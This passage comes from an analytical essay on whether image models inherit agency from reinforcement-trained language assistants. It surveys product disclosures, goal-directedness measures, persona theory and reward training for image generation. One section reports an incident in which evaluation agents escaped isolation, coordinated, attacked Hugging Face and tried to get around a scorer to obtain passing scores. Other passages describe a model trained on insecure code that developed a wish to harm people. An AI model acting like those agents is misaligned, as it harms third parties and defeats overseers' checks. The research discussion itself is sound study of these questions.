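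This mode looks much more like an agent at work than a single pass from prompt to picture does, but it is hard to tell which network does what. OpenAI writes that the mode adds "reasoning and tool use to the image generation process" and draws on "our reasoning stack". It also mentions a "thinking mode checkpoint" (a saved version of a model's weights) and a thinking model that it trained to turn harmful requests into safe ones through Safe Completions, a method it also used for GPT-5. So at least one model involved in making these pictures has had a form of training that OpenAI gives its assistants.

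That model might only reason and write better prompts, in which case the network that draws may have had no such training. Or one network might reason and then produce the image, as ToolArtist does, and premise 1 would be close to true. A separate prompt-writer seems somewhat more likely, since the API works that way. Index.vn also reported that the mode brings reasoning from OpenAI's o-series, a line of language models, into image creation, but this account is second-hand and would also fit a single network trained by similar methods. OpenAI's card for Images 2.0 doesn't describe the architecture, so it doesn't settle the question.

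The training section of OpenAI's next card, the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, is about data. It lists public internet data, data from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate, then describes how OpenAI filters out personal information and harmful content. The mention of human trainers suggests some post-training, but OpenAI names no method and does not mention reinforcement learning. The launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), covers editing, speed and product features.

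Other companies disclose more. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026), dated four days before that launch, states that the model is a diffusion model trained with a flow-matching loss. A similar statement from OpenAI would remove much of the uncertainty about how its models draw, but it would not establish whether they share weights with an assistant.

The image model in version 2.5 appears to do some of the reasoning itself. OpenAI tested it on questions written for language models and had it draw both its working and its answer in the picture. There would be little point in this test if OpenAI thought the mainline model did all the reasoning.

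Version 2.6 may take this further. OpenAI launched it on November 4, 2026, when people were creating 4 billion images a week with its products, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). The API has a new complexity setting, which controls how much the model plans a scene before generating it, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). Complexity affects how much goes into the scene, while the older quality setting affects detail. OpenAI recommends low complexity for most edits and higher levels for pictures with many elements or constraints.

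If this planning happens inside the image model, that model may now make some of the choices that the mainline model used to make when it rewrote the prompt. It would then be misleading to treat the image model as a passive instrument, even if it shares nothing with the assistant. But the planner could also be another language model that OpenAI has placed in front of the generator and sells under the same name. According to the summary in OpenAI's *Deployment safety* listing, the system card for 2.6 covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. The summary does not mention architecture or training. The GPT-6 models have separate cards.

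### Gemini and Grok

Google's documents give premise 1 more support. In its model card for Gemini 3 Pro Image, Google states that the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro and lists reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback, where a critic is a model that scores another model's output. If that entry describes the image model's own training, the network that produces these pictures was trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI does not claim this for its image models in the cards for 2.0 and 2.5.

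"Based on" could mean several things, however. Gemini 3 Pro Image could be the finished assistant with image output switched on, or a copy of it that Google trained further on pictures. It could also be a copy of the model from before the assistant training, with its own reinforcement learning afterwards, in which case premise 1 would be false. The feedback might have been about picture quality, text, or both.

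Google's API page for the model lists thinking as supported, and function calling and code execution as unsupported. The support for thinking suggests that the model can reason before it draws, without a second model to write its prompt. That fits the inheritance argument better than OpenAI's pairing of two models does. Function calling lets a model operate external software, and it is a large part of why people call assistants agents. Google's further training may have left this ability out, or Google may simply not have enabled it for this product. Either way, developers get a system that can reason about a picture but has fewer ways to act than a typical assistant.

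Google has since released Nano Banana 2, which Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* identifies as Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. It shares the Gemini name with Google's language models, but that is weak evidence that it shares their weights, since GPT Image models also have "GPT" in their names.

Grok's chat model also gets images through a tool call. xAI introduced the image model Aurora in December 2024 and described it as an autoregressive network trained on interleaved text and images. OpenAI described GPT-4o similarly a few months later, but xAI presented Aurora as a separately named image model. An image generator can therefore be autoregressive and trained on a lot of text without being the assistant the user is talking to.

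### What is known about shared weights

| Product | What the company states | What one can infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o image generation, later GPT Image 1 | It is autoregressive and embedded in GPT-4o, and the chat model calls it as a tool | It probably has a diffusion-based decoder | Whether the weights that drew had the chat model's post-training |
| GPT Image 1.5 | It is a new image generation model | It is separate from the mainline models that call it | Whether it derives from a language model |
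| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | Thinking mode adds reasoning and tools, and the thinking model had Safe Completions training | The thinking model may be a language model that writes prompts | Whether the thinking model also draws |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | OpenAI lists data sources and filters, and a mainline model rewrites prompts in the API | The image model can do some reasoning of its own | Whether it derives from a post-trained assistant |
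| Images 2.6 | Developers can adjust how much planning precedes the picture | Some planning may have moved out of the mainline model | Which network plans, and whether it also draws |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | It is based on Gemini 3 Pro, supports thinking and lists reinforcement learning | It is a relative of the assistant, perhaps a close one | Whether it branched off before or after the assistant training |
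| Grok | The chat model calls an image tool | The image model is separate | Whether the two share any training |

Outsiders could investigate part of this for OpenAI's models without further disclosure, because the API returns the rewritten prompt along with the picture. An experimenter could request the clean-up poster many times under two goals, such as attracting volunteers and attracting donations, and record how often a heron appears under each. They could then send the rewritten prompts directly to the image model, without the conversation. If herons appear as often under each goal as before, the mainline model made the choice in text and the image model carried it out. If the link between goal and heron weakens, the image model was probably responding to something in the conversation that was missing from the prompt.

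## What agency reinforcement learning gives a language model

An assistant's pictures can inherit agency only if the assistant has some, even if it draws them itself. Premise 2 of the inheritance argument is that reinforcement learning provides that agency. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a more exact version of the working definition used so far, in which an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

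### Changing what an action does

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

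and if it chooses left, 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese therefore goes right. If an experimenter changes q to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. A rock that happens to fit a pipe also produces a result, since it blocks the water, but it would stay the same if somebody widened the pipe. Kenton and colleagues do not count the rock as an agent.

The mouse has to be aware of the change, perhaps from repeated trials. Humans are easier to test because experimenters can tell them about the change. A thermostat fails the test because, if an engineer replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching on the cooler in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the replacement, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

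Kenton and colleagues reason the same way about reinforcement learning. Training in a changed environment would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent. The finished policy generally isn't, because nothing adjusts it any more. Taken at face value, this counts against premise 2, since the agency would belong to the training run rather than the trained network.

Unlike most such policies, a language model can respond to a change described in its prompt, even though its weights stay fixed. If the prompt for the river clean-up poster mentions that pictures of litter have brought out more volunteers than pictures of herons, an assistant may well switch to litter. If being able to respond to such information helps to qualify humans as agents, it would be odd to ignore that ability in a language model.

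### A thermostat and two chess models

Passing this test does not by itself show where the agency comes from. Suppose one language model has only learned to continue records of chess games, and another has also been rewarded in training for winning. The organisers then change the rules so that the player who gets checkmated wins. The equivalent change for the thermostat is replacing its heater with a cooler.

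| System | Nobody mentions the change | The input describes the change | Designers or trainers take the change into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | It makes a cold room colder | It cannot read the description | The designers reverse the switch |
| Model that continues game records | It plays as before | It may play as people do in that variant | It copies the players in the new records, good or bad |
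| Model rewarded for winning | It plays as before | It adapts if its training taught it to use stated rules | It learns whatever moves now win |

Both chess models could adapt when the input describes the new rules. The model that continues records could do so by predicting the moves of people who play the variant, since they try to get checkmated. To tell the models apart, an experimenter needs a game in which the likely next move differs from the best one, such as a game that begins with a string of blunders. A good predictor should keep blundering, because weak players do, while the model rewarded for winning should play as well as it can.

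An assistant is trained first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning. When it picks the picture that will bring in more volunteers, it may be trying to recruit volunteers or just producing what a competent designer would produce in such a conversation.

### Scoring how well a goal explains a choice

Kenton and colleagues' test sorts systems into agents and non-agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures the degree to which a system pursues a goal. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. The measure compares two predictions of the system's behaviour, one assuming that it pursues a goal with some degree of competence and the other that it chooses at random.

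For a single choice, the goal-based prediction is

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

Here s is the situation, d is one of the options, and U is the utility, a number that says how well the goal is met. The sum runs over all the options d′. β expresses how reliably the system picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high values it almost always chooses the best. With n options, the score is

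MEG = maximum over β of the average of [log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting β predicts this 80% rate, which gives an average log probability of −0.50. Predicting left and right with equal probability gives −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options.

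The same calculation works for the poster. Suppose an assistant chooses between drawing a heron and drawing litter over many trials, and the information in the prompt favours each picture in half of them. An assistant that picks the more effective picture 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always draws a heron scores 0, because the hypothesis that it is seeking volunteers predicts its choices no better than a coin toss. But if the heron were more effective in every trial, this assistant would score 0.69, the same as one that always picked the more effective picture. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is seeking volunteers unless the experimenter varies which picture works better.

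The choice of outcome to measure also matters. If the goals can be chosen flexibly enough, any system that behaves predictably is maximally directed at its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. The same must be true of an image model and its pictures, so a useful test has to score something the picture affects, such as attendance.

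One of their theorems also implies that if a poster affects attendance only through how inviting it looks, an assistant that pursues attendance will appear at least as directed at making inviting pictures as at raising attendance. The score therefore can't distinguish this assistant from one that has only learned to draw inviting posters. An experimenter would have to find cases where the two goals call for different pictures, such as when a gloomy picture draws a crowd.

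MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure only on small problems, such as a grid with a cliff along one edge. The score fell towards zero as they made the policy more random. It also fell when they made the goal easier to reach, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition on conceptual and technical grounds, finds problems with searching for goals inside a network as well, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It is right that the score depends on choices the observer makes. But ordinary observation can show whether an assistant switches from herons to litter when the facts about volunteers change, and the inheritance argument can start from little more than that.

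### Simulators, characters and optimisers

People who agree about what an assistant does may still disagree about what, if anything, has the goal. In 2022, the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed the simulator reading, according to which the network does not have the goal. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains that a GPT model simulates how texts play out, much as physics simulates how events do. It relays Janus's story of a user who got a poor answer from the model, then a good one after asking how a very smart AI would answer the same question. On this reading, when the model gave the poor answer, it was continuing a text in which somebody had asked a question rather than trying to answer the question.

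The main support for this reading is that the model's predictions in pretraining do not affect what comes next, because the documents already exist. Pretraining therefore does not reward the model for bringing about one outcome rather than another. The model can continue the speech of a schemer and then that of the detective who catches him without favoring either. But this argument does not apply to reinforcement learning, which rewards results.

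*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea to assistants. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. In their account, a network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The goals then belong to the Assistant, roughly as a character's goals belong to the character and not to the novelist. Marks and colleagues credit Janus, Murray Shanahan and colleagues, and others with earlier versions of the idea. Shanahan and colleagues described it in 2023 as role play, in which a chatbot that talks about what it wants is playing the part of somebody who wants things.

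Some odd results fit this account well. Researchers trained a language model to insert security flaws into code, and in conversations unrelated to code it began to express a wish to harm people. When they changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, but kept the training examples otherwise the same, the model did not develop this wider hostility. Marks and colleagues explain that sabotaging code unasked is evidence of a malicious character, while doing so on request is evidence of an obliging one. If training had only strengthened particular outputs, the wording of the request should have mattered much less.

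In another case, researchers began a response for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about hiding its secret goal, then had the model complete it. The model wrote that the goal was to manufacture paperclips, a stock example in stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that anything in Claude's training rewarded an interest in paperclips. This is a reason to be cautious about any goal stated in a model's output, whether in text or in a comic.

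The persona account leaves open whether the network also has goals of its own. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views, from the network as something like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals, to the network as an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In an intermediate case, a company trains a model to keep users engaged, and the network learns to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention. The network as a whole then pursues engagement through a fairly simple selection mechanism, even if none of the characters care about it.

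On the optimiser reading, reinforcement learning over long tasks makes the network itself pursue outcomes. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen without any character to imitate, since networks trained from random weights have become superhuman at chess and Go with no human games in their data. Long tasks strengthen the case. When a reward depends on the outcome of hundreds of steps, successful attempts will tend to include looking for missing information and recovering from mistakes. Training makes these behaviours more likely, and they look much more like pursuing a goal than writing a single pleasing reply does.

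The researcher Alex Turner has argued that reward shapes a model's dispositions but need not become what the model seeks. In ToolArtist's recipe, for example, the score affects how the weights change, but the network need never receive it as an input. If a company rewarded posters that judges liked, the resulting model might aim at the judges' approval, aim at good posters, or only have picked up a habit, such as drawing herons. All three could earn the same reward in training. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce agency but does not guarantee it, and the reward alone is not enough to determine which goal a model has acquired.

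How much of an assistant's agency comes from characters depends partly on how much post-training adds to the network's existing abilities. Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence. In one study, language models had difficulty learning encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, which suggests that post-training mainly draws on existing abilities. In another, small pretrained models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would leave more room for goals outside any character. They add that the persona account did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an informal impression from people who develop and study these models.

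### Before and after post-training

One experiment compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same network before post-training. Both were given a text in which a user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer one of the tasks, such as working out the odds of a dice roll, and to avoid the other, such as writing a program to help poison a water supply. The text stopped just before the result of the coin flip. In one version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it strongly favoured the preferred task, while the pretrained network typically gave each result a probability of around 50%.

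Post-training had therefore given the network a tendency to steer towards particular outcomes. The tendency appeared outside the Assistant's speech, since the missing words belonged to the user. This makes it somewhat more plausible that the tendency could reach image tokens too. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because post-training also includes imitation of good answers. It also does not establish that the network has goals apart from the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues point out that the Assistant's traits might affect everything the network writes, or that the network might have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer.

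Other observations suggest that the network has no settled goal when the Assistant is absent. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation, the model treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. This behavior can be explained without a network pursuing its own ends behind the Assistant, though it doesn't rule one out. Post-trained models do contain some internal features that their pretrained versions lack. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, these made up less than 1% of the features, but even a few new features could matter a lot.

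### How hard models try

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how far assistants use the abilities they have towards a goal they have been given. Their measure is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model builds a tower 17 cm high. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, and the model's skills should allow it to reach 18 cm. Its score is 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm that its skills should add over random choice. The score separates effort from ability, since a model with poor skills can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

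Everitt and colleagues tested each of a model's skills separately, then simulated how well it would do if it used all of them fully. In one task, the model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of around 10%. They first asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then used those errors to simulate how tall a tower it would build if it measured just as carefully during the full task.

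Tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 found that most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results but didn't close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait of a model.

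These results do little to settle premise 2. All eight models were already assistants, so comparing them does not show what reinforcement learning contributed. Everitt and colleagues measured only how well the models pursued the goal in the prompt. A model that stopped measuring early might have been pursuing a different goal, such as giving the short answers its training favoured. They also excluded models that reason at length before acting, because these often made up the environment's replies. Companies have since trained models much more heavily for long tasks, so the shortfall in 2025 is a poor guide to current models.

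*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines both a model's behaviour and its internal representations. It argues that success at a task is becoming a weaker sign of what a model is pursuing, because a model with different goals might still find it useful to be helpful. An assistant that makes an effective poster for a volunteer clean-up may want people to volunteer, or it may want a good rating from the user.

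### Agents that went beyond their tasks

An incident in July 2026 provides stronger evidence that newer models behave as agents. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents, running on several of its models, a test of cybersecurity skills. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave it access to more than a thousand transcripts.

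About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, though they recognised that it was outside their tasks. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gain information for the others.

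This case is a good test of the working definition because the agents acted on a mistaken expectation. Within hours, they had found an illegitimate way to produce the answers. They did not rely on it, because they expected the scorer to check how they had produced the answers, and they spent much of the following days trying to get around that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check. The agents therefore acted according to the effects they expected, not the effects their actions would have had, which is hard to explain as a habit or an accident.

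The incident is less informative about where this agency came from. The agents' preoccupation with the scorer looks like what the optimiser reading would lead us to expect after a great deal of reward training. But their assignment also amounted to getting a passing score, and a determined character in a story might go to similar lengths for it. Some of the agents' reasoning was very human in tone, and one wrote "OH MY GOD!" on discovering the others. METR did not compare these models with versions trained without reinforcement learning. It also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the overall findings.

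### Weights, persona or running system

Premise 2 holds in a modest form. Post-trained networks now reliably behave in ways that depend on the expected results, and reinforcement learning very probably contributes to this. Whether their images inherit this agency depends on what has it. The three main candidates are the network's weights, the persona the network produces, and the running system, which is the model together with its instructions, memory and tools.

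| What has the goal | What one would expect to observe | What this would mean for images |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The goal persists when the model plays another character or continues a plain document | Anything the same weights produce could serve the goal, including image tokens |
| The persona | The goal appears when the model is acting as the assistant and fades when it plays somebody else | Images could serve the goal if the model stays in character while it draws |
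| The running system | The goal depends on the instructions, notes and tools, and disappears without them | Images could serve the goal even if a separate model draws them |

The coin-flip experiment gives some support to the view that the agency is in the weights, though leakage from the persona would explain the result about as well. The July incident is partly a case of agency in a running system. According to METR, the agents divided up the work, with one assigning tasks to many others, and together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. The effort persisted largely because newly arriving agents could read and act on shared messages.

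If the agency belongs only to the running system, the inheritance argument is much weaker. Suppose a chat model keeps notes on past clean-ups, looks up the attendance figures and then requests a picture of a heron from a separate image generator. The model is part of a system that tries to recruit volunteers. The picture serves that goal, but the image generator doesn't inherit it, just as an office printer doesn't inherit the goal of a leaflet it prints. The same was true of ChatGPT when it used DALL-E. Native image generation makes a difference only if the goal is in the weights, or in a persona that is active while the model draws.

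The persona account gives some reason to doubt that image tokens work like words in this respect. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly reuses existing characters because the outputs it trains for are things a helpful, knowledgeable person might say. They contrast this with strange outputs that decode into the movements of robotic arms, for which the data contains no character to reuse. Image tokens fall in between. No human draws by picking codes from a list of thousands, but the pretraining data is full of pictures that people made or chose for a purpose, often with text that makes the purpose clear.

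## Reinforcement learning on the images themselves

Training on long text tasks is one possible source of agency in an assistant's pictures. Developers also reward unified models for the pictures they make, so the network that draws gets some reinforcement learning directly. Such a network satisfies premise 1 of the inheritance argument in a narrow sense, because it has been through a form of post-training whether or not it descends from an assistant. But the premise matters only if the training produces agency, and a model may learn something quite different from being scored on pictures than from doing long tasks.

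### From scores to weights

Most of these systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers first developed for language models. For each prompt, the model makes a group of pictures, and a scorer gives each a reward. As in ToolArtist, a picture's advantage A is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose that a model draws four posters for the river clean-up, and they score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6. The squared distances from it are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05, so the standard deviation is √0.05 = 0.224. The advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The program now adjusts the weights to make the choices behind the first two posters more probable and the choices behind the other two less probable. It does so by maximising

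J = average of min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · D

The average runs over all the choices in all the pictures. For each choice, r is its probability under the adjusted weights divided by its probability when the model made the picture. The clip function holds r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which keeps any single update small. If ε is 0.2, a choice in the best poster can contribute at most 1.2 × 1.34 = 1.61, so making that choice more than 1.2 times as probable adds nothing further. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before this training, and β sets the weight given to D.

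The advantages depend only on how the pictures compare with each other. Four much worse posters that score 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have the same advantages as the four above. *AdaGRPO* (Bu, Ling and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a flaw, because training then encourages a picture that is below the model's usual standard whenever it scores above its group's average. If all four posters score the same, the model learns nothing from them.

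This method suits image tokens directly, since the network gives each token an explicit probability. Denoising needs a modification, because the usual fixed path from noise to picture leaves no probabilities to raise or lower. Flow-GRPO, a 2025 method, adds a little fresh noise at each step:

next picture = current picture + (corrected direction) · Δt + σ√Δt · ε

Here ε is the fresh noise and σ is its strength. The network gives the direction, and the correction keeps the overall distribution of pictures the same despite the noise. Each step is now a random draw centred on the point that direction leads to. The program can calculate how probable the draw was, and training can move the centre towards draws that led to better pictures.

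### UniGRPO

In *UniGRPO* (March 2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and ByteDance combined the two versions in one training run. They used BAGEL, the model with one set of weights for language and another for the picture it is drawing. The model first reasons about the request in text and writes a fuller description, then draws. The researchers treat the reasoning and drawing together as a single Markov decision process. This is a sequence of states in which a policy picks an action, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

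| | While the model reasons | While it draws |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the text so far | The prompt, the finished text, the noisy picture and the time step |
| Action | The next token | The next, slightly cleaner version of the picture |
| Reward | None | None until the picture is finished, then a single score |
| Weights with their own learning rate | The language weights | The image weights |

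For each prompt, the model writes 24 pieces of reasoning and draws one picture from each. A reward model, trained on users' preferences, scores how well the finished picture matches the prompt. The program turns the 24 scores into advantages and applies each one to both the text and the drawing of that attempt. The total objective is

J = J_text + λ · J_flow

with λ set to 1. The reward model never sees the reasoning, so a piece of reasoning can earn credit only through the picture that follows it.

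The learning rate for the image weights is 30 times that for the language weights. Liu, Ye and colleagues do not state whether the drawing objective also changes the language weights. It could, because BAGEL's image side receives vectors from the language side at every layer, and ordinary training sends corrections back the same way unless the researchers block them. If they did, the language side learned only from the words it wrote.

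To save computation, the program adds noise and trains the model only within a three-step window of the 25 denoising steps. The settings place this window among the first five steps. Early steps largely determine a picture's overall structure, according to a survey of GRPO by Liu and colleagues, so the reward probably affects composition more than texture. If the written description of the clean-up poster had left open whether to include a heron, these early steps would settle it.

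The original BAGEL did not follow instructions very well, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples. They then compared training the reasoning, the drawing or both. The model reasons before it draws in every row below.

| What reinforcement learning trained | Text alignment | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.777 | 0.82 |
| The reasoning | 0.808 | 0.88 |
| The drawing | 0.821 | 0.86 |
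| Both | 0.838 | 0.90 |

ByteDance's own text alignment test has 150 prompts with four pictures each, and a vision-language model checks every picture against a list of points. Since the reward model also judges how well pictures match prompts, some of the improvement on this test may reflect similarities in how the two models score pictures. GenEval shows a similar pattern.

Training both parts worked best, raising the GenEval score by 0.08, compared with 0.06 for training the reasoning alone and 0.04 for training the drawing alone. The joint gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, so the two kinds of training seem partly to fix the same faults. Training the reasoning alone achieved three quarters of the joint gain, which supports the worry about ToolArtist's captions, that a model may make most of its goal-directed choices in words and use the image side to carry them out. But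 training the drawing alone also helped, so the reward improved the image side in a way that did not depend on better descriptions.

The change in the reasoning is clearest in counting. When the fine-tuned BAGEL reasoned before drawing, its GenEval score for counting fell from 0.83 to 0.63. Reinforcement learning on the reasoning raised it to 0.87, and training both parts raised it to 0.91. In one published example, the prompt requested six cups in two rows, seen from above. Before reinforcement learning, the model chose a flat design style, gave the cups three pastel colours and added geometric patterns. After the reward had taught it to add fewer details of its own, it specified "exactly six identical cups" and stated that nothing in the scene should change.

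Oddly, some of the later reasoning describes the picture as accurate before the model has drawn anything. This may just be a habit that didn't lower the score. It can't be an attempt to influence the reward model, which receives only the picture. The researchers set the penalty for drifting from the reference model to zero for text, so little in the training would have removed the habit. They also acknowledge that a single final score can reward a good picture that came from flawed reasoning.

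### Rewarding a plan and the image tokens

*T2I-R1* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had earlier applied the same idea to a shared-token model, Janus-Pro. The model first wrote a plan for the picture. The program then gave it the prompt, its plan and a token that opens an image, and the model sampled the image tokens. Each attempt received one advantage, applied to every token of the plan and the picture.

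The main difference from UniGRPO is that in Janus-Pro, corrections for words and for image tokens affect largely the same weights. If a reward instils some disposition in the drawing, this design gives it the most direct route into the text, and vice versa. But Janus-Pro can't switch from planning to drawing itself, so the program controls when that happens. In an assistant that chooses when to draw, training can shape that decision too.

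The plan lets the model use knowledge it would otherwise fail to draw on. When a prompt asks for the flower cultivated in the country where Amsterdam is located, the model identifies it in the plan as a tulip, while the original Janus-Pro fails to produce a valid picture. Jiang and colleagues report that their model outperforms Janus-Pro by 13% on T2I-CompBench, which tests combining objects and attributes, and by 19% on WISE, whose prompts require world knowledge.

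They average the scores of several reward models, partly so that the model can't do well by exploiting the weaknesses of one. A preference model predicts which pictures people would like, a question-answering model checks objects and their attributes, and an object detector checks what is present and where. When the prompt specifies a spatial relationship, the detector's reward is

R = 0.6 × position score + 0.4 × share of the objects found

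If the prompt is "a heron to the left of a boat", a picture with both objects clearly apart and in the right places scores 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. If the heron is on the wrong side, the picture scores 0.4. The detector doesn't measure whether the picture would make anyone want to visit the river.

### Pictures that the model scores itself

In the systems above, an outside model supplies the score. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, a paper from March 2026, had the model score its own pictures. Their method, called GvU, shows the finished picture to the model and calculates how probable the model finds the original prompt as a description of it:

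reward = [p(T₁ | I) · p(T₂ | I, T₁) · … · p(T_L | I, T₁ … T_L₋₁)]^(1/L)

I is the picture, and T₁ to T_L are the tokens of the prompt. Taking the L-th root stops long prompts from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens. Suppose the prompt is "two white herons", each word is one token, and the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The product is 0.008, and the reward is its cube root, 0.2. If the picture shows only one heron, the probability of "two" might drop to 0.0125. The product would then be 0.001 and the reward 0.1.

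Pan and colleagues applied this to X-Omni, in which an autoregressive model samples image tokens and a diffusion model renders them. They trained it on 50,000 text prompts, without images or an outside scorer. Its GenEval score rose from 0.68 to 0.81, and its score on GenEval++, a harder version, rose from 0.282 to 0.404.

They also tried GvU on a version of X-Omni that was much worse at drawing, with a GenEval score of 0.21, but slightly better at understanding images. GvU raised that score by 138%, to about 0.50. This has some bearing on premise 3, the claim that what a network learned in training governs its images as well as its text. The weaker version could recognise things in pictures that it could not draw, so a network can hold knowledge that has little influence on its images, and training with a reward strengthened that influence. Dispositions might also need training that links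 them to drawing, although the experiment tested only knowledge.

A model could exploit a self-scored reward by writing the prompt in large letters across the picture, which would make the prompt very easy to predict. Pan and colleagues do not report this behaviour, and lettering alone could not explain the gains on GenEval, which checks for the objects themselves. But the reward only measures how well this particular model can recover the request from the picture, and a person may need something different from it.

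### Effects on understanding and on drawing

Rewarding a model for its images could damage its other abilities, especially in designs that share many weights. For GvU, the effect on image understanding was close to zero. Its scores improved on one of six tests and fell slightly on the other five. Five of the six tests are scored as percentages, and none of those scores moved by more than 0.7 points. On a seventh test, MMT-Bench, the overall score rose from 49.76 to 49.92. Pan and colleagues concede that the gains in understanding are modest, but they emphasise five MMT-Bench categories that gained between 1.4 and 5.1 points, and argue that better drawing improves fine-grained understanding. Because the overall score barely changed, those gains probably represent few questions or are offset by losses in other categories.

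The clearest evidence of damage comes from training by imitation. In *CyCLeGen*, Shan, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned PlanGen, a shared-token model that can turn a layout (a list of boxes, each with a description of the object in it) into a picture and find the layout of an existing picture. Fine-tuning it only on drawing reduced its precision at finding layouts from 27.7 to 8.4. Fine-tuning it only on finding layouts made its drawing worse, with colour accuracy falling from 82.7 to 76.9.

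This result is a problem for the inheritance argument. If a company copies a finished assistant and trains the copy further on pictures, the copy satisfies premise 1 by descent. But if picture training can remove more than two thirds of one ability, it might also weaken the dispositions that the network gained from assistant training. Descent alone therefore does not show that the copy still has those dispositions. PlanGen has only 1.5 billion parameters, however, and a larger model might forget less.

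CyCLeGen avoids the damage by using each task to check the other. The model draws a picture from a layout, then finds the layout in its own picture. It also finds the layout of a real picture, then draws a new picture from that layout. The rewards combine a score for the picture with a measure of how well the layout boxes overlap. After this training on about 8,000 samples, precision at finding layouts was 28.3 and accuracy on colours was 84.2, both a little above the original PlanGen. Recall, the share of objects that the model finds, rose from 51.6 to 71.1. The model also got better at writing captions, although the reinforcement learning did not include captioning.

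Much of this seems to come from the check itself. In one comparison, reinforcement learning without it barely changed most scores. In another, it lowered the overlap between requested and drawn boxes from 62.9 to 57.0, while the full method raised it to 64.8. However, the full method also made the pictures statistically less like real ones, with an FID of 15.6 instead of 13.9. Shan and colleagues conclude that reward training alone does not make the two abilities support each other.

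*LaViDa-R1* mixes text and picture tasks more broadly. Li and colleagues trained one model on mathematics, questions about images, locating objects and editing pictures, using a single objective:

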